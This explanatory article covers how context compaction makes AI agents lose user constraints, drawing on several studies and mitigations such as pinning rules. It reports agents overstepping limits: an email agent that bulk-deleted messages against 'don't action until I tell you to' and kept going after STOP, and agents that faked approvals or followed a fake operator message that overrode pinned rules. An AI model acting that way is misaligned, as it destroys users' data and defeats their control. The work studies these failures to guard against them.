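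3. It removes the history from the model's input and puts the summary there instead, usually with the operator's fixed instructions (the system message) and a request to continue.

The summary is now the agent's memory, apart from any files it can still open.

Summaries omit a great deal. In tests by Wang and colleagues, language models summarised histories of 100,000 tokens in about 350 to 860 tokens. Cim and colleagues found that when the history grew 48-fold, the summary grew only about threefold, falling from 48% of the history's length to 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. Ten summaries of the same long history differed more from one another than ten summaries of a short one, so whether a summary includes an instruction may depend partly on chance.

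### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a person's computer. In the post that Willison quotes, Yue says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She sent it several messages from her phone, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer.

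Yue's explanation is that compaction removed her instruction. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had worked well for weeks in a test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction.

This is her own diagnosis. Another user suggested that the agent had other instructions telling it to be proactive. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replies that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some. A lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since those messages were new.

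### The same failure in an experiment

Wang and colleagues built an inbox of 460 emails, large enough to trigger compaction. Their agent ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with the Pi prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. A scripted user asked the agent to suggest deletions but to wait for permission before deleting anything, and never gave it. The delete tool worked without further checks.

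The researchers ran the task up to compaction 20 times, then continued from each summary five times, each with a different neutral message such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of the 100 sessions.

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the instruction to wait | 25 | 2 |
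| Had lost the instruction | 75 | 28 |

They then repeated all 100 continuations with the same summaries and inboxes, but restated the instruction in the first message after compaction. This time the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. Because nothing else had changed, the missing instruction must have caused much of the harm. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only 20 different summaries, and only five of them kept the instruction.

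One summary turned the user's request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads only this summary can't tell whether the user asked for suggestions or deletions, so it ends up with a proxy objective, like the agent in the load/unload corridor.

### How often summaries lose constraints

The instruction to wait is a side constraint, which is a user's instruction about how to carry out a task. A side constraint applies until the user changes or withdraws it, or until its scope ends. Removing it doesn't change the task's goal, but it does change which ways of reaching that goal are acceptable.

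Wang and colleagues measured how often such constraints disappear. They wrote 15 constraints, such as never opening a confidential folder or always giving measurements in metric units, and inserted each one into the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. They then shortened the histories. One method kept only the last five turns, another deleted individual words, and the others had language models write summaries.

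On average, only 17% of the constraints survived, but the results varied widely. The two methods that wrote no summary kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept 98% in the research setting, 88% in tool use and 7% in chat. Each chat history joined more than a hundred separate conversations on average, so an instruction from the first one may have looked out of date. The loss is therefore probably smaller in a single continuous conversation.

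An agent might obey a constraint even if the summary omits it, so the researchers also tested behaviour. They gave a model a new request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. The compliance rate C is how often the model chose that response. They define

effective retention = (C with the summary − C without the constraint) / (C with the constraint restated − C without the constraint).

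"Without the constraint" means that the model saw the full history with the constraint never inserted. Effective retention is 1 if the summary preserves the constraint's whole effect on behaviour and 0 if it preserves none. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt in the tool-use setting, it was

(60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 0.28.

When the model had the full history in its context, including the constraint, its compliance was only 65.1%, or 0.36 on the same scale. So even without compaction, it often failed to follow an instruction from about 100,000 tokens earlier. Compaction lowered compliance further, but the length of the history already accounted for much of the failure.

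Wang and colleagues also studied 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems given to coding agents. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. Compliance after compaction was still 80–86%, compared with 93–98% when the researchers restated the constraint. The agents had worked under these constraints from the start, so the rest of the record may have contained hints of them. For the same reason, there was no history without the constraint to compare with, so the researchers could not calculate effective retention.

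### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on tasks that take an agent hours. They used the same agent program to run Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000. The agents had to write code to replicate research papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour (ProgramBench) or give a small language model further training (PostTrainBench).

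They compared five strategies:

- The model summarises its own history, which is the usual method.
- The program also clears old tool outputs.
- The program also saves a full copy of the history to a file.
- The program removes old reasoning before the model writes the summary.
- A smaller model writes the summary.

None of the other compaction methods did better than the usual one. Removing reasoning or using a smaller summariser lowered some models' PaperBench scores by up to 20 percentage points and made no difference to others. The timing of compaction mattered little for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the lowest threshold, where it compacted about 15 times per run, as with the highest, where it compacted twice. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on PaperBench when it compacted often, and Gemini compacted too rarely to show whether timing mattered.

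*CliffCompaction* (2026) found similarly small effects on coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the model Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks when compaction began at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and 59.2% with its full context.

The summaries still omitted rules, even though the models had been explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. ProgramBench prohibits copying the original program, using the internet, and basing the new program on the original instead of writing it from scratch. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of the increase may reflect which models reached the later summaries, because those that summarised most often also omitted the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

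Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries dropped 19% of these constraints overall, but the rate varied by type.

| Type of constraint | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

What an agent can recover from its files explains much of this pattern. An agent that has forgotten how far it got can look at the code it has written, which also reflects what the user asked it to build. But a ban on internet access appears only once, in the first message, and the agent can't recover it from the code. Even a saved copy of the history helps only if the agent has a reason to open it. Salle and colleagues also suggest that models write summaries to help them continue the task, and an agent can continue without the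 rules, though not correctly.

ProgramBench scores a program by the share of tests it passes. A program copied from the internet can pass them all, so an agent that forgets the rules won't necessarily score lower and may score higher. It is then pursuing a proxy objective that the benchmark rewards.

Salle and colleagues recalculated the scores on two benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of each task's average however often the agent compacted. The new scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. But runs with more compactions were also longer, which gave the agent more time to break a rule for reasons unrelated to compaction.

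In a more direct comparison, agents that had been through a compaction broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, ten did so before the first compaction. The study therefore shows that summaries lose rules, but it does not show that losing them makes agents cheat.

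### When losing a rule changes behaviour

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives stronger evidence of harm, using tests in which the forbidden action always comes up. Each test begins with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. The agent does other work, the program compacts the history, and the user then asks for what the rule forbids. Across seven models and nine rules, the agents never broke a rule when they had the full history, but they broke one in 30% of sessions after compaction.

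Chen checked the cause by editing the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put it back.

Chen also had one model act on a summary written by another. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 sessions for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
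|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it acted on its own summaries, but it broke the rule about half the time when it acted on other models' summaries. Whether the rule was broken depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it, so a designer who tests only the acting model could miss the problem.

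After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for five company-specific rules, but by only 6 for four general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow such norms because of their training, even if nobody has stated them. Compaction therefore increases violations most for rules that a model couldn't have guessed.

### Comparing the measured losses

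In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) asked models to halve the length of 20 real instruction files for coding agents while keeping every safety rule word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five. Some of this loss may come from the scoring, because the researchers cut overlong outputs before counting the rules. The paper's discussion of limitations also gives a lower range for a single round, 19–42%, without explaining the difference.

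| Study | What the models summarised | Rules lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Long histories with one constraint at the start | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding histories with real constraints | At least 71% |
| Chen | Short sessions, with a tight word limit for the summary | 78% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Instruction files, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% after one round, 90% after five |
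| Salle and colleagues | Long programming tasks with three rules | 31% in the first summary, 64% in the tenth |
| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions | 19% |

The highest rates come from tests that make a rule hard to keep, either by stating it only once at the start of a very long history or by leaving very little room in the summary. When Chen reduced the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The rate for real coding sessions is probably the best guide to ordinary use, but it comes from only 44 sessions, and it was 24.5% when a second model judged them.

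Newer models may lose less. Of the four models that Salle and colleagues tested, the oldest, GPT-5.3-Codex, dropped the most rules. Their study appeared in October 2026 and none of the four is among the latest models, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

### Ways to keep instructions

Asking the summariser to preserve constraints helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues added this request to Anthropic's prompt in the chat setting, retention rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another. Calling a constraint important and repeating it also helped, but the benefit of repeating it levelled off after about 30 times.

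Compacting earlier makes each summary more reliable. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens. But the agent then has to compact more often. In one of Cim and colleagues' tests, agents compacted 15 times with a threshold of 16,000 tokens and twice with a threshold of 96,000. If each of 15 summaries independently had a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would survive all of them with probability

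0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21.

Storing the rules separately works better. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message as it arrived, pick out any lasting constraint and add it to a list. After compaction, the program attached this list to the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The small model chooses what to keep when the user gives the instruction, before thousands of tokens of other work follow it.

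Chen's version, which the paper calls pinning, reinserts the rule word for word after every compaction. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so they weren't refusing everything. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well, because the program doesn't summarise that message. But users often can't edit the system message, and they give many instructions during the conversation.

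A separate store can hold only what the program recognises as a rule. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" reads like a plain fact, although it limits what a medical agent may prescribe. In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, a language model recognised every rule written as a command but only 62% of those written as facts. Their alternative, which checks whether removing a sentence could make some action unsafe, raised the figure for facts to 90% but led to a few more mistakes on the other forms.

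### Instructions that have changed

A stored rule can also go out of date. The list in Wang and colleagues' design only grows, and they describe no step for removing a constraint that the user has withdrawn. They never withdraw any of the constraints they insert, so their tests don't show what would happen if a user did.

Suppose a user tells the email assistant to ask before deleting anything, later says it no longer needs to ask, and then tells it to ask again. The small model leaves out constraints that are already on the list, so it might treat the last message as a duplicate of the first. The newest entry would then be the permission to delete without asking, and the assistant might delete something against the user's latest instruction.

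Pinning a rule's wording doesn't preserve its current status. After compaction, the assistant may still have the instruction to wait for confirmation but no record of whether the user has confirmed.

Someone also has to decide which messages can change that bit. Chen tested whether agents still followed pinned rules after receiving a fake operator message that claimed to replace them. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and fell only to 10% when the pinned text stated that nothing in the conversation could override it. An agent that ignored every message claiming to change its rules would also ignore genuine changes. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing rules, one that text in the conversation can't imitate.

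### Rules that the agent can see and still breaks

In 13 of Wang and colleagues' 100 inbox sessions, the agent deleted emails right after the user restated the instruction to wait. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted a message. In another, it called the delete tool at the same time as it asked for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Chen's agents never broke a pinned rule in the main tests, but those tests were easier than the inbox case. In the tests, the agent received one request that clearly conflicted with the rule. The inbox agent had hundreds of messages to get through, repeated requests to continue, and sometimes a summary that described deletion as the task. A rule added to such a summary contradicts it, and the agent may follow either one.

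In real sessions, agents also break rules that their summaries have kept. Salle and colleagues found 33 constraints that agents broke after a compaction, 26 of which were still in the summary. Even perfect summaries would probably not have prevented most of those violations.

A program can enforce some rules itself. For example, a mail program can disable its delete button until the person confirms, and that rule holds even if the agent's summary omits it. This works only for rules that a program can check. A program can't easily block a breach of "use the primary source, not a secondary one", so the agent has to remember that instruction and follow it.
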